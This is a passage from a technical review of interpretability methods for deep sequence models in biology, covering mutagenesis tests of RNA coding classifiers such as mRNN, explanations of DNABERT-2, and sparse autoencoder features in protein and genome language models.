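In silico mutagenesis replaces letters of the input and records how the output changes. The usual version tries every possible single-letter substitution, which takes three runs of the model per position, or 6,000 for an RNA of 2,000 letters. For a model that sorts RNAs into coding and noncoding, Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, score a mutation that turns sequence x into x′ as

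ΔS = log ( P(coding | x′) / P(noncoding | x′) ) − log ( P(coding | x) / P(noncoding | x) )

A mutation that lowers the coding probability from 0.9 to 0.5 scores −2.2, the change in log-odds using natural logarithms. This shows that the output depends on that letter in that sequence, but it doesn't identify the units involved. Testing one letter at a time can also miss redundant sites. If a sequence has two GATA sites and one is enough for a confident prediction, destroying either may change the output very little.

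Changing two letters at once can reveal whether the effect of one depends on the other. The researcher compares the effect of the double change with the sum of the two single effects. A difference means that the letters interact, at least on the scale used. Suppose each of two mutations lowers the log-odds of "coding" by 2, from a starting value of 3, and the two effects add exactly. The probability falls from 0.95 to 0.73 with either mutation alone and to 0.27 with both. The joint drop of 0.68 is larger than the sum of the single drops (0.44), so the mutations seem to interact on the probability scale, although they don't on the log-odds scale.

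The same logic works for whole motifs. Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Unveil cis-acting combinatorial mRNA motifs by interpreting deep neural network*, used a convolutional network with a GRU on top to predict how long messenger RNAs last in the cell. They scrambled motif A, motif B or both, and compared the predictions. If *o* is the prediction for the intact sequence, *a* the one with only motif A intact, *b* the one with only B intact and *n* the one with neither, the motifs act independently when

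o − n = (a − n) + (b − n)

For 17 of the 39 motif pairs tested (44%), the combined effect differed significantly from the sum of the separate effects, although the paper's introduction puts the share at over half. One pair was the PUF element (UGUAHAUA, where H is any letter but G) and GGACU, a site where cells often chemically modify the A. Each motif shortened the predicted lifetime, and together they shortened it by more than the sum (p = 0.0048, 278 sequences). A strict correction for testing 39 pairs would raise this p-value to about 0.19, so the result for this pair is suggestive at best.

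Zeng and colleagues used a weaker method to decide whether a single motif raises or lowers stability. They compared the measured values of RNAs that activated a filter with those of RNAs that did not. This comparison can show that filter activity correlates with the measured values, but not that the network uses the filter.

### mRNN, a network for telling coding from noncoding RNA

mRNN, by Hill, Kuintzle and colleagues (2018), in *A deep recurrent neural network discovers complex biological rules*, is the fullest example of these methods applied to a recurrent network trained on biological sequences. They interpreted the network through its output and through mutations, without assigning meanings to single hidden units.

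A messenger RNA, or mRNA, contains a coding region that the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, reads in three-letter units called codons. Most codons stand for an amino acid, but the stop codons UAA, UAG and UGA mark the end of the protein. The coding region normally starts with AUG and has an untranslated region on either side. A long noncoding RNA is not known to code for a protein, but it can look much like an mRNA. It may still contain an AUG followed by a long stretch without a stop codon in the same reading frame, so telling the two apart is not trivial.

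mRNN is a GRU network that turns each letter into 128 numbers and reads the whole RNA. Hill and colleagues trained it on 16,000 mRNAs and 16,000 long noncoding RNAs, all between 200 and 1,000 letters long. Before the main training, they pretrained it on copies of these sequences with random letters inserted. They tested it on 500 mRNAs and 500 noncoding RNAs from genes that were not in the training data.

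An average of the five best models was significantly more accurate than CPAT, FEELnc and longdist, three established programs that use human-designed features such as the length of the longest open reading frame. The gap was widest for mRNAs with coding regions of at most 50 codons. The average identified 79.2% of them, and the other programs identified 63% to 67.6%.

### The three-letter rhythm

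Shuffling the coding region changed mRNN's score far more than shuffling the untranslated regions, so most of the information mRNN used was in the coding region. Hill and colleagues then made every possible single-letter substitution in 59,133 mRNAs shorter than 2,000 letters and averaged the changes in score at each position around the start and stop codons.

Mutations had little effect before the true start codon and a much larger effect after it, where the effect also followed a three-letter pattern. Mutations that made a codon in the reading frame more like a stop codon consistently lowered the score, such as changing UAC to UAA, which ends the protein early. The three-letter pattern was missing around AUGs before the coding region and around CUGs used as a control. Near the end of the coding region, stop-like codons lowered the score before the true stop codon but not after it.

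In these mutations, UAA had different effects in and out of the reading frame, which is strong evidence that mRNN's output depends on the frame. A unit that responded to UAA wherever it occurred could not produce this difference, so the network's hidden state must carry information about the frame. The mutations don't show whether that information is held in one unit or many.

Destroying the true stop codon raised the score, which Hill and colleagues interpret as a sign that the network gives longer reading frames higher scores. Scoring this way helps separate mRNAs from noncoding RNAs, but it poorly reflects what happens in the cell. A ribosome that passes the stop codon adds unwanted amino acids to the protein, and the cell may destroy the RNA.

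They also tried all pairs of substitutions in two mRNAs of under 500 letters each, almost two million combinations in total. For each pair of positions *i* and *j*, they calculated

ΔS_syn(i, j) = min [ ΔS(i, a, j, b) − ΔS(i, a) − ΔS(j, b) ]

where the minimum is over the nine possible choices of new letters *a* and *b*. A strongly negative value means that the two changes together do more damage than expected from each alone. In the mRNA for SPANXB1, a protein found in testis and some cancers, one mutation changed AAG to the stop codon UAG and another changed AAC to AAA. Together they lowered the score by 6.8 times the sum of their separate effects. Elsewhere in the same mRNA, changing UGU to UAU made up for part of the damage from a new stop codon. Some of the ten strongest pairs were as far as 200 letters apart and reversed the network's classification.

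Taking the minimum of nine values makes a negative result more likely, and the strongest pairs come from a very large search in two RNAs. The examples show that mRNN can combine information over long distances, but not how often it does so.

### Jumps in the score and eleven codons

Hill and colleagues also recorded the score after each letter of an RNA, as in the output-score method of Lanchantin and colleagues. In a classifier that uses only the last hidden state, each score depends on all the rows of the activation map, weighted by the output layer, so nobody has to choose a unit by eye.

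To find jumps, they smoothed the curve and calculated how much it rose over each stretch of 50 letters. They found a significant jump in 412 of the 500 test mRNAs and 47 of the 500 noncoding RNAs. Some difference was inevitable, because a network that classifies well must raise its score somewhere in most mRNAs. They judged whether a jump was significant by comparing it with the jumps in noncoding RNAs, so the noncoding count also depends on the method.

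The position of the jumps is more informative. They were most common inside the coding region, shortly after the start codon. In a press release from Oregon State University, David Hendrix, who led the group, said the network's decision came about 200 letters after the start codon, long before the stop codon. In some mRNAs the score rose only when the network reached a coding region more than 4,000 letters from the beginning of the sequence, although no training sequence was longer than 1,000 letters.

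Hill and colleagues then counted codons in the 50 letters around each jump and compared them with the 50 letters before. Eleven codons, including AAC, UAU and AUC, were significantly more common at the jumps, and the group named them translation-indicating codons. Nine of the eleven were also enriched in a separate set of mRNAs with long untranslated regions before the coding region.

To test how much these eleven codons reveal, Hill, Kuintzle and colleagues built a rule that does not need the network. From each AUG, it counts how many of the codons appear in the same reading frame, ending at the first stop codon or after 1,000 nucleotides. The RNA's score is the highest of these counts. In their 2017 preprint, the rule separated coding from noncoding test RNAs with an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.942, compared with 0.957 for CPAT. The published version gives 0.953 for the rule and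 0.969 for CPAT.

The eleven-codon rule comes close to a dedicated program, but it also uses the start codon, the reading frame and the stop codon, so longer reading frames tend to get higher counts. If all 61 amino-acid codons were equally common, a frame of 300 codons would contain about 54 from any list of eleven, and a frame of 50 would contain about 9. Running the same rule with eleven random codons would show how much of the 0.953 comes from frame length.

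Finally, Hill and colleagues mutated the codons in the computer and measured the jumps again. Mutating one of the eleven codons made the jump smaller 94.7% of the time, compared with 59.9% for control codons, the ones least enriched at the jumps.

### What the mutations prove

The gap between 94.7% and 59.9% shows that the rise in mRNN's score depends more on the eleven codons than on the controls, which is causal evidence about the network. The 59.9% is also a more useful baseline than 50%, because a jump is the steepest part of its curve, so almost any change to the sequence is more likely to flatten it than steepen it.

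The percentages measure how often a jump shrank, not by how much. Some mutations may also do more than remove a codon, since two of the nine single-letter changes to UAU produce a stop codon, and mRNN's score falls at stop codons anyway. Replacing each codon with another for the same amino acid, such as UAU with UAC, would avoid this. The controls were the codons at the opposite end of the ranking, so randomly chosen codons might have given a smaller gap.

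Even a perfect result would not show that ribosomes use these codons to decide what to translate. mRNN learned to separate two classes of RNA and could use any difference between them. For example, AAC, which encodes asparagine, may be common after a start codon only because many proteins need asparagine there. The codon would then be a consequence of translation rather than a cause, but the network's score would still depend on it.

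Hill and colleagues mention one case in which such a codon matters in cells. In a disease-causing variant of the CFTR gene, changing AUC to AUU, which codes for the same amino acid, altered the folding of the mRNA and reduced the amount of protein. They say future work must establish whether the eleven codons have a more general role. This case concerns mRNA folding in a single gene, so it gives little reason to think that the codons act as a signal to ribosomes.

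### The follow-up to mRNN

Valencia and Hendrix returned to the problem with a non-recurrent model called bioseq2seq. Its encoder applies filters to the frequencies in a sequence, which suits a signal that repeats every three letters, and a Transformer then generates the output. They trained versions of it on RNAs from eight mammals. One version only classified each RNA, as mRNN did. Another also generated the protein sequence, with extra training weight on the classification and the first amino acids.

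The version that also learned translation classified better than the one that only classified (F1 score 0.961 against 0.911). Valencia and Hendrix trained five copies of each version and compared their in silico mutagenesis scores on 286 RNAs. The median correlation between copies was 0.86 for the version that also learned translation and 0.53 for the other. Two classifiers trained the same way can therefore differ considerably in which letters they score as important. mRNN was also trained only to classify, so the exact list of eleven codons may depend partly on the training run. Repeating the search on each of the five models in the mRNN average would test this.

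The two versions also relied on different features. Destroying the start codon strongly lowered the score of the version trained to translate, but not the classifier's. An early stop codon had a similar effect, and the classifier had learned little about it. Two models can thus get most answers right on the same task with quite different rules, only some of which resemble the cell's.

In the version trained to translate, mutations that swapped one codon for another with the same meaning tended to raise the score if the new codon ended in C and lower it if it ended in U. Valencia and Hendrix compared these effects with the tRNA adaptation index, which measures how well a codon matches the cell's supply of tRNAs, the molecules that deliver amino acids. The correlation was 0.45, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation. This fits the idea that the model learned something related to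 efficient translation, but tRNA supply and codon frequency are correlated in many genomes, so the model could have learned only the frequencies.

They also tested whether gradients could replace the slow process of mutating every letter. Their method follows the gradient part of the way from the real sequence towards a sequence of one repeated letter. It approximated the mutation results much less well for the version that had learned translation, whose behaviour was closest to biology, than for the version that only classified.

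### TranslationAI and a laboratory test

A finding from the network TranslationAI led to a laboratory experiment. Fan, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of RNA translation with a deep learning architecture*, trained it to mark the start and end of the coding region in an mRNA. It is a convolutional network with 32 layers and no recurrent state. Its filters skip over letters at increasing distances, so each prediction uses up to 2,000 letters on either side. On mRNAs from chromosomes left out of training, the area under its precision-recall curve was above 0.99.

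They then altered the mRNAs in the computer. Deleting one or two letters from the coding region sharply lowered the scores, while deleting three had little effect, so the output depends on the reading frame. Replacing codons with more preferred ones for the same amino acids raised the scores, and using less preferred ones lowered them. *Mutate and observe*, a study of networks that predict where translation starts, also used point mutations and found that early stop codons were harmful and the letters around the start codon were important.

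The result of such a test can depend on how the sequence is changed. Shuffling the untranslated region before the coding region reduced the score of the true start, but deleting all except 50 letters of the untranslated regions hardly affected it. Fan and colleagues say the reason is unclear. Shuffling may create new AUGs that compete with the real one, whereas deletion removes competing AUGs. If so, the shuffling experiment would overstate how much the network depends on the original sequence there.

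Fan and colleagues warn that the perturbations show how the model makes its predictions and that cells may use a different mechanism, so they also ran laboratory experiments. According to SUSTech's *TranslationAI* (2025), a summary from the university where the group's leader works, the network's predictions suggested that ribosomes stop more reliably when the codons just before the stop codon are rich in C and G, and read through more often when codons for the same amino acids are rich in A and U. The group confirmed this in several reporters, engineered genes whose products are easy to measure. The published paper by Fan and colleagues (2025) also describes the role of codon usage in ending translation as experimentally validated.

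The reporter results support a claim about cells that no analysis of the network could establish. They do not settle the mechanism, because replacing A and U with C and G changes how the RNA folds as well as its codons. They also do not show that the network uses these codons for the same reason as the ribosome, or that its other suggestions are right. Engineered genes may also behave differently from natural ones. Schlusser, González and colleagues (2024) found in *Current limitations in predicting mRNA translation with deep learning models* that models of translation generalised poorly to other datasets, particularly those of natural mRNAs.

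Researchers could test mRNN's eleven codons in a similar experiment by replacing them near the start of a reporter gene with other codons for the same amino acids and measuring how much protein the cells make. They would also need a second set of replacements that keeps the folding and letter composition as close as possible to the original.

Such tests are rare. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to survey 3,575 papers that applied interpretation methods in genomics, and checked a sample of 100 by hand. Only 2.81% of the papers used laboratory experiments to validate an interpretation, and nearly half relied on inspecting the results by eye. They recommend choosing the cases to test at random from the whole range of scores and registering them in advance, because testing only the most confident ones would hide failures.

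### Testing explanations of DNABERT-2

Newer genome models are too large for most researchers to study unit by unit, so many use methods that assign each input letter a share of the prediction. These explanations need the same tests as activation maps. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) tested one such method, AttnLRP, which works backwards through the network and divides the prediction among the pieces of the input. They applied it to DNABERT-2, a Transformer that reads DNA in pieces of varying length, and compared it with a similar method on convolutional networks, using human promoters (the regions where copying of a gene begins) and fruit-fly enhancers.

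In their main test, they altered the highest-scoring positions, from 1% up to 50% of the sequence, and measured how far the prediction fell. They replaced the letters with an unknown symbol, a random letter or the complementary letter. This generally changed DNABERT-2's predictions at least as much as it changed those of the convolutional networks. Altering the lowest-scoring positions, up to 20% of the sequence, changed the predictions little. The scores therefore do point to positions that affect the output, though a comparison with randomly chosen positions would have shown how much better than chance they are.

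Much of the score in these explanations went to the two special markers at the ends of the input, which correspond to no letters of DNA. Kurth and colleagues left these out and rescaled the rest, so their maps show only how the remaining score is divided. On the enhancers, DNABERT-2 and the convolutional network were almost equally accurate (78% and 77%), but their explanations for the same sequences often marked very different letters as important.

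Every pattern that Kurth and colleagues extracted from DNABERT-2's explanations matched a known motif in JASPAR, and they conclude that such models can help generate biological hypotheses. But in the promoter data, most matches were to GC boxes, which are short binding sites rich in G and C. The promoters were 62% G and C, and the comparison sequences were 48%. A model that used only this difference would also rely on GC-rich stretches, and these would match GC boxes too. Kurth and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be using this difference.

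Zhou and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion about explanations of genome models. They applied five explanation methods to DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and a version of the Nucleotide Transformer, each trained to predict the binding of five transcription factors. The average rank correlation between any two methods was below 0.4. They also checked whether each sequence's highest-scoring stretch overlapped the known binding site. On the Nucleotide Transformer, overlap was good for CTCF, which has a long, distinctive motif, and the median overlap for GATA1 was between 0.2 and 0.4. Overlap was close to zero in most sequences for SP1, which binds GC-rich sites, and TBP, which binds AT-rich ones.

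The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Kurth and colleagues pooled high-scoring stretches from many sequences into patterns, and a pooled GC-rich pattern can match a motif even if the highlighted letters lie outside the binding site in each sequence. Zhou and colleagues checked whether the highlighted letters lay in the binding site of each sequence. An explanation can fail their test and still describe the model correctly. If a model predicts SP1 binding from the overall share of G and C, an accurate explanation should be spread over the sequence and miss the site. The models in both studies could have used this shortcut, because neither study matched the G and C content of its negative sequences to that of the positives. Retraining the models on matched sequences would show whether the explanations move to the binding sites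 when composition no longer predicts binding.

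## Sparse autoencoders in protein and genome models

A network usually spreads a property over many hidden units, so a single row of an activation map shows only part of it. Since 2024, many researchers who study protein and genome models have therefore turned from units to features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature has a value at every letter, as a unit does, so researchers still draw it along the sequence and compare it with known biology. This comparison can go wrong in the same ways as it does for units, and some of what the features show may also come from the autoencoder's settings rather than from the model.

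### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the vector of activations that a model holds at one position of a sequence. A common SAE computes

z = ReLU(E (x − b) + e)

x̂ = b + D z

The matrix E and the vector e turn x into z, a much longer vector with one entry per feature, and the function ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. The matrix D then rebuilds x. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is the constant vector b plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation. Training minimises the rebuilding error together with a penalty on activity:

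L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

A larger λ leaves fewer features active at each position but makes the rebuilt vector less accurate. The penalty also shrinks the activations of the features that remain active.

The top-K variant drops the penalty and trains on the error alone, keeping the k largest entries of z and setting the rest to zero. It reconstructs activations better for a given number of active features, and the researcher sets that number directly. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, chose it for their SAEs on ESM-2, a Transformer that learns to predict hidden amino acids in a protein. They caution that specialised features may take over cases that belong to a more general one.

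The two invented units from earlier show how this can happen. With "GATA site" and "GC-rich region" each written as +1 or −1, unit A held half their sum and unit B held half their difference. Two different dictionaries reconstruct these units' activations exactly.

| | Unit A | Unit B | Active in dictionary 1 | Active in dictionary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATA site, GC-rich | 1 | 0 | "GATA", "GC-rich" | feature 1 |
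| GATA site, AT-rich | 0 | 1 | "GATA" | feature 2 |
| No site, GC-rich | 0 | −1 | "GC-rich" | feature 3 |
| No site, AT-rich | −1 | 0 | none | feature 4 |

Dictionary 1 has the constant vector (−1, 0), a "GATA" feature with direction (1, 1) and a "GC-rich" feature with direction (1, −1). It separates the two properties, unlike the units. But it needs two active features to represent a GATA site in GC-rich DNA. If k is 1, only dictionary 2 works, and it has no feature for GATA sites in general.

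Something similar seems to happen in real models. Adams and colleagues found several narrow features for alpha helices in ESM-2 rather than one general feature. For example, some are active only at the beginning of a helix, others only in helices buried inside the protein, and others only in helices of a certain length.

### Feature tracks and annotations

A dictionary of 10,000 features gives an activation map with 10,000 rows, almost all zero at any one position. Researchers therefore draw one row at a time, as a track along the sequence or as colour on the folded protein. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, do both, and print each amino acid's letter taller where the feature is more active.

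InterPLM trained SAEs on the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers of 320 units, with 10,240 features for each layer. It compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, including binding sites, disulfide bonds and whole domains. It rescaled each feature's activations to between 0 and 1, counted the feature as on above each of five cutoffs, and kept the cutoff with the best F1 score. F1 combines recall with precision, which here is the share of amino acids where the feature is on that lie inside the annotation.

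Simon and Zou counted a protein domain as found if a feature marked at least one amino acid in it, because ordinary recall penalizes features that mark only a few positions in a long domain. For example, one feature is active on two conserved positions in the domain of tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. All its marks in 45 test domains were correct, but the domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so it marked only 1.1% of their amino acids and had an ordinary F1 of about 0.02. With the new definition of recall, its F1 is 1.

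By this measure, up to 2,548 features per layer matched some annotation with an F1 above 0.5 in both of two separate sets of 25,000 proteins, compared with at most 46 single units per layer. (A later review, *From conservation scores to language models*, gives 2,309 features.) These counts exaggerate the difference because the dictionary is 32 times as large as the layer. The matches make up 25% of the features and 14% of the units. The range of annotations is more informative. Features matched 143 kinds and units matched 15, although having more features also gives each annotation more chances of a match.

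The matches between SAE features and biological annotations do not come from dictionary size alone. Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2, trained SAEs of the same size on the shuffled model, and found hundreds of features for single amino acids but none for any biological annotation. They tried fewer training settings for the shuffled model (6 per layer instead of 20), but this is unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

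In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of recall affects the scores of units too. They studied Boltz-2, a co-folding model, which predicts the joint structure of a protein and the molecules bound to it. Such models keep one vector for each element (an amino acid or ligand atom) and another for each pair of elements, so a complex with 300 elements has 90,000 pair vectors. PairSAE compresses the pair vectors into a summary of each element's role, adds this to the element's own vector and learns one set of features from both. The table gives the share of UniProt annotation kinds that at least one feature or unit matched with an F1 of at least 0.5.

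| | Recall by single amino acid | Recall by whole complex |
|---|---|---|
| PairSAE features, better of two layers | 29.1% | 53.2% |
| Single units of ESM-2 | 0.8% | 19.7% |

With the looser recall, the units' share is about 25 times as high and the features' share not quite twice as high. The features have the higher share in both columns, but the units come from the last layer of a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE. The same test on Boltz-2's own units would show how much the SAE adds.

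PairSAE rebuilds the vector for a pair as the sum of one part from each element, so it cannot easily represent a property that holds only for that combination, such as contact between two particular amino acids.

Migliorini and colleagues draw some features as tracks above the UniProt annotation for the same protein, much like the annotation tracks in LSTMVis. One feature matches disulfide bonds with an F1 of 0.79, scored per amino acid, and another matches transmembrane regions with an F1 of 0.58. These scores cover many proteins, but the tracks shown are examples chosen because they match well.

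A feature can also fail to match a database's annotations because an annotation is missing. One InterPLM feature marks a single conserved position in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. It was strongly active in one protein that has no Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, but the motif is annotated for that protein in another database, InterPro. Activation maps of single units rarely gave results that could be checked like this. For a different feature, Simon and Zou propose new binding sites that are not confirmed in any database, and they say the sites need further validation.

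### Protein families

Many features are specific to one protein family. Adams and colleagues trained their SAEs on a larger, 650-million-parameter ESM-2 and called a feature family-specific if its activation could identify members of one family with an F1 above 0.7. One such feature is strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin, and only weakly active on similar helices elsewhere. It would correlate poorly with helix labels across all proteins, the test Alley and colleagues applied to UniRep's unit 341, even though it reliably marks one particular helix. Other features are active across families, including one for disordered regions, which have no fixed shape.

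Adams and colleagues found more family-specific features when the SAE had a smaller k or a larger dictionary, and they found the most in the early to middle layers of ESM-2. Because the count depends partly on the SAE's settings, it does not measure how much of ESM-2 is devoted to families.

Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) reached similar results with a different method in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*. They trained SAEs on ESM-2 activations for single amino acids and on one vector for each whole protein. Many of the whole-protein features were closely associated with terms from Gene Ontology, the standard vocabulary for what genes do. According to MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, protein family and certain metabolic and biosynthetic functions were among the properties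 the features most often encoded.

A feature for a whole protein has no track, so nobody can check where in the sequence it responds. Whole-protein features also make the problem of related sequences worse, because a feature that only recognises a family will match the Gene Ontology term for the family's function. Telling whether a feature recognises the family or the function requires families that evolved the same function independently. Related sequences are a problem for the InterPLM test too, because Simon and Zou describe no step that keeps relatives out of the second set of proteins.

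### Features as predictors

A feature can be useful for prediction even if its name is wrong. For example, the group that built Evo 2, a genome model trained on DNA from all domains of life, trained an SAE on its activations and reported features that follow coding sequences, exon-intron boundaries, and prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the prophage feature, number 19746, on all its test genomes. In some genomes the feature was active cleanly within the prophages, but in others it had a noisy baseline or was active in scattered places unrelated to prophages.

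They then grouped the active positions into regions and scored them by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The feature averaged 0.636, and a neural-network classifier built on Evo 2 averaged 0.680. The feature's score is good given that it emerged without prophage labels, although people needed labels to find it in the dictionary. Someone who had seen only the clean genomes would have expected a higher score.

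The SAE for ESMC-6B, a protein language model with 6 billion parameters, turns the 2,560 activations at each amino acid into 16,384 features, of which exactly 64 are active. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used it to assign bacterial and archaeal enzymes to 161 subclasses by the reaction they carry out. They described each protein by its 64 most active features and trained a linear classifier on 3,894 proteins. On a test set of 974 proteins, they compared it with the same kind of classifier trained on three-letter strings and with BLASTp, the standard search for similar sequences.

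| Method | Right at first guess | Right within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Three-letter strings | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| 64 features, on or off | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| Same features plus their activations | 85.6% | 90.5% |

BLASTp found no similar protein in the training set for 123 of the test proteins, and these count as errors. For the other 851, its first guess was right about 92% of the time. For the 123 without a match, the features gave the right subclass within five guesses 62.1% of the time. It would therefore make sense to use BLASTp where it finds a match and the features where it doesn't.

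The table has no row for a classifier trained on the 2,560 original activations. Without it, the results show that ESMC encodes much about enzymes, but the SAE may have contributed little. Adams and colleagues made this comparison for ESM-2 on four tasks, including thermal stability and location in the cell. Linear classifiers trained on SAE features did about as well as those trained on the original activations, and in most layers they were better at predicting helices and sheets.

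Hu and colleagues also held out whole subclasses and tested whether the classifier could identify the broader class, one of seven. It was right 47.7% of the time, compared with 26.6% for three-letter strings. They give chance as 14.3%, but the result is also well above the 22.6% that always naming the largest class would score on their full dataset.

The features are appealing because each has a description that can help explain a prediction, but the prediction comes from many features together. For hydrolases, enzymes that use water to break bonds, the most informative feature has a label about the geometry of a particular catalytic site. Its mutual information with the class is only 0.025, about 3% to 5% of the uncertainty over whether an enzyme in the dataset is a hydrolase. A reader who sees only that label gets a neater explanation than the classifier's weights would support.

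### Labels written by language models

The ESMC dictionary has 16,384 features, too many to inspect by hand, so a system based on the language model GPT-5 wrote the descriptions. It placed 3,096 features under structural motifs, 2,984 under ligand-binding sites and 1,189 under catalytic function. Some groups still label features by hand. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes the search for a feature's physical meaning as heavily dependent on expert judgement.

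Simon and Zou tested whether feature descriptions written by the language model Claude could predict activation. For each of 1,200 features, they gave Claude about 40 proteins with different levels of activation and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would be active on other proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72.

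This is a weaker test than it seems, because Claude predicted only the highest activation anywhere in the protein and could see the protein's database entry. A description such as "active on kinases" can score well even if the feature marks a single amino acid unrelated to how kinases work.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, treated each feature's label as a testable hypothesis. They took 141 features from the middle of Boltz-1, the predecessor of Boltz-2, and first checked whether each was coherent. They showed a language model four stretches of protein where the feature was active and one where it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For 17 of the features, the language model was right at least 50% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

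A simple rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted was right in 36.3% of all trials, slightly more often than the language model (34.3%). Sixteen of the 17 features also passed the test when this rule replaced the language model as judge.

In a separate request, the language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, which Jedryszek and Crook split into two claims, one about the amino acid and one about the context. A feature described as "active on amino acids that hold zinc" should favour annotated zinc sites. They tested this only among histidines and cysteines, the amino acids named in the claim, because zinc sites contain many histidines and a feature that simply marks histidine would otherwise pass.

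All 17 amino-acid claims held, which was expected because the language model had seen the highlighted letters. Of the 16 testable context claims, 11 held. Leaving out the proteins the language model had seen did not change any result.

The clearest success was a feature for the histidine of the HRD motif (histidine, arginine, aspartate), which lies in the catalytic region of protein kinases. The feature was active on 9 of the 23 HRD motifs in the data. It was 114 times as common there as among histidines in general, with a 95% interval of 68 to 178. In proteins that contain the motif, it was not active on any other histidine.

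Even a correct claim about a feature's context shows only an association. Jedryszek and Crook say that testing whether Boltz-1 uses these features would require an intervention.

### Random models and repeated runs

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveys 138 studies of SAEs on text. One of its more troubling findings is that, in several settings, SAEs trained on randomised language models received overall interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real ones. In InterPLM, by contrast, SAEs trained on the shuffled ESM-2 did not match those trained on the real model.

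The likely reason is that the scores measure different things. The shuffled model still had hundreds of features for single amino acids, and many of them would probably pass the odd-one-out test used on Boltz-1. A random-weight control is therefore informative only when a feature cannot score well just by recognizing individual letters of the sequence, as with Swiss-Prot matches for binding sites.

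Retraining an SAE on the same model can also give a different dictionary. Jedryszek and Crook compared three SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For each annotation and each of 21 layers, they took the best-matching feature from one SAE and checked whether the other two both had a close counterpart.

| Kind of annotation | Mean F1 of the best feature | Share found in all three SAEs |
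|---|---|---|
| Identity of the amino acid | 0.84 | 56% |
| Helix, sheet and other structure | 0.67 | 16% |
| Function in Swiss-Prot | 0.21 | 15% |

The features that interest biologists most recur least often across runs. The HRD feature and four zinc features did not recur reliably, yet their activity matched the annotations well, so a feature that does not recur can still describe something real. Jedryszek and Crook checked whether the same information was spread over other features in the other runs and found no sign of it, but they had only five features to test. The exact boundaries of such a feature may not match those of a concept in the model.

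Some dictionaries also have far fewer usable features than their size suggests. In Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, 72% of the features trained on AlphaFold3 were never active on any input, compared with almost none for the same SAE on the text model GPT-2. In the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the layer.

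Some sparse autoencoder features start out always active or never active (dead) because a few activations in these models are large and nearly constant. Suppose one activation is always about 1,000 while the rest vary by about 1. A feature with a starting weight of 0.01 on that activation gets +10 at every position and is always active, and a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and is never active. Subtracting the average activation before training removes most of the problem. It cut dead features at the start of training from 83% to almost none on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Failing to find a feature in an uncorrected dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

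The number of features a top-K SAE recovers also depends on k. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with artificial activations built from 128 known features, where a top-K SAE recovered 98.4% of them with k set to 20 and only 23.4% with k set to 50. Nobody knows the right value for a real protein model.

Researchers usually choose among SAEs by benchmark scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the standard set for text models and found that two of the six evaluations failed badly. At some settings, their scores fell as the SAE trained for longer, so an untrained SAE would score better. Chanin then trained four similar SAE designs three times each and computed 34 scores for each. Only seven scores could reliably tell the designs apart, and four of those measure only reconstruction error.

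Biologists can partly avoid this problem by scoring SAEs against curated annotations. But Simon and Zou chose the best of 20 SAEs per layer by how well it matched annotations, and a choice among similar SAEs could depend on the random start here too. *ProtSAE* (2025) describes an SAE that uses annotations during training, on the grounds that ordinary features still mix several concepts. Matching its features to the same annotations afterwards would be a weaker test, because the training already rewards the match.

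### Steering and other interventions

Defenders of SAEs point to interventions as evidence that features are more than good correlates. To steer a model, a researcher changes one or more entries of z to new values z′ and passes on

x′ = x + D (z′ − z)

This form keeps the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Passing on only the reconstructed vector would mix the effect of the change with the effect of the SAE's errors.

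Simon and Zou tried this on collagen-like sequences, in which every third amino acid is glycine. They took a short sequence with one visible glycine and a hidden amino acid three positions later. When they raised three features that are active on such repeating glycines in natural proteins, at the visible glycine only, ESM-2 gave glycine a higher probability at the hidden position. Three other features that only mark glycine changed the prediction just at the position where they were raised. This is a good causal test because both sets of features mark glycine, but only the first represents the spacing of the repeat. The pattern is very simple, however, and Simon and Zou say that steering more complex biology will need better ways to measure success.

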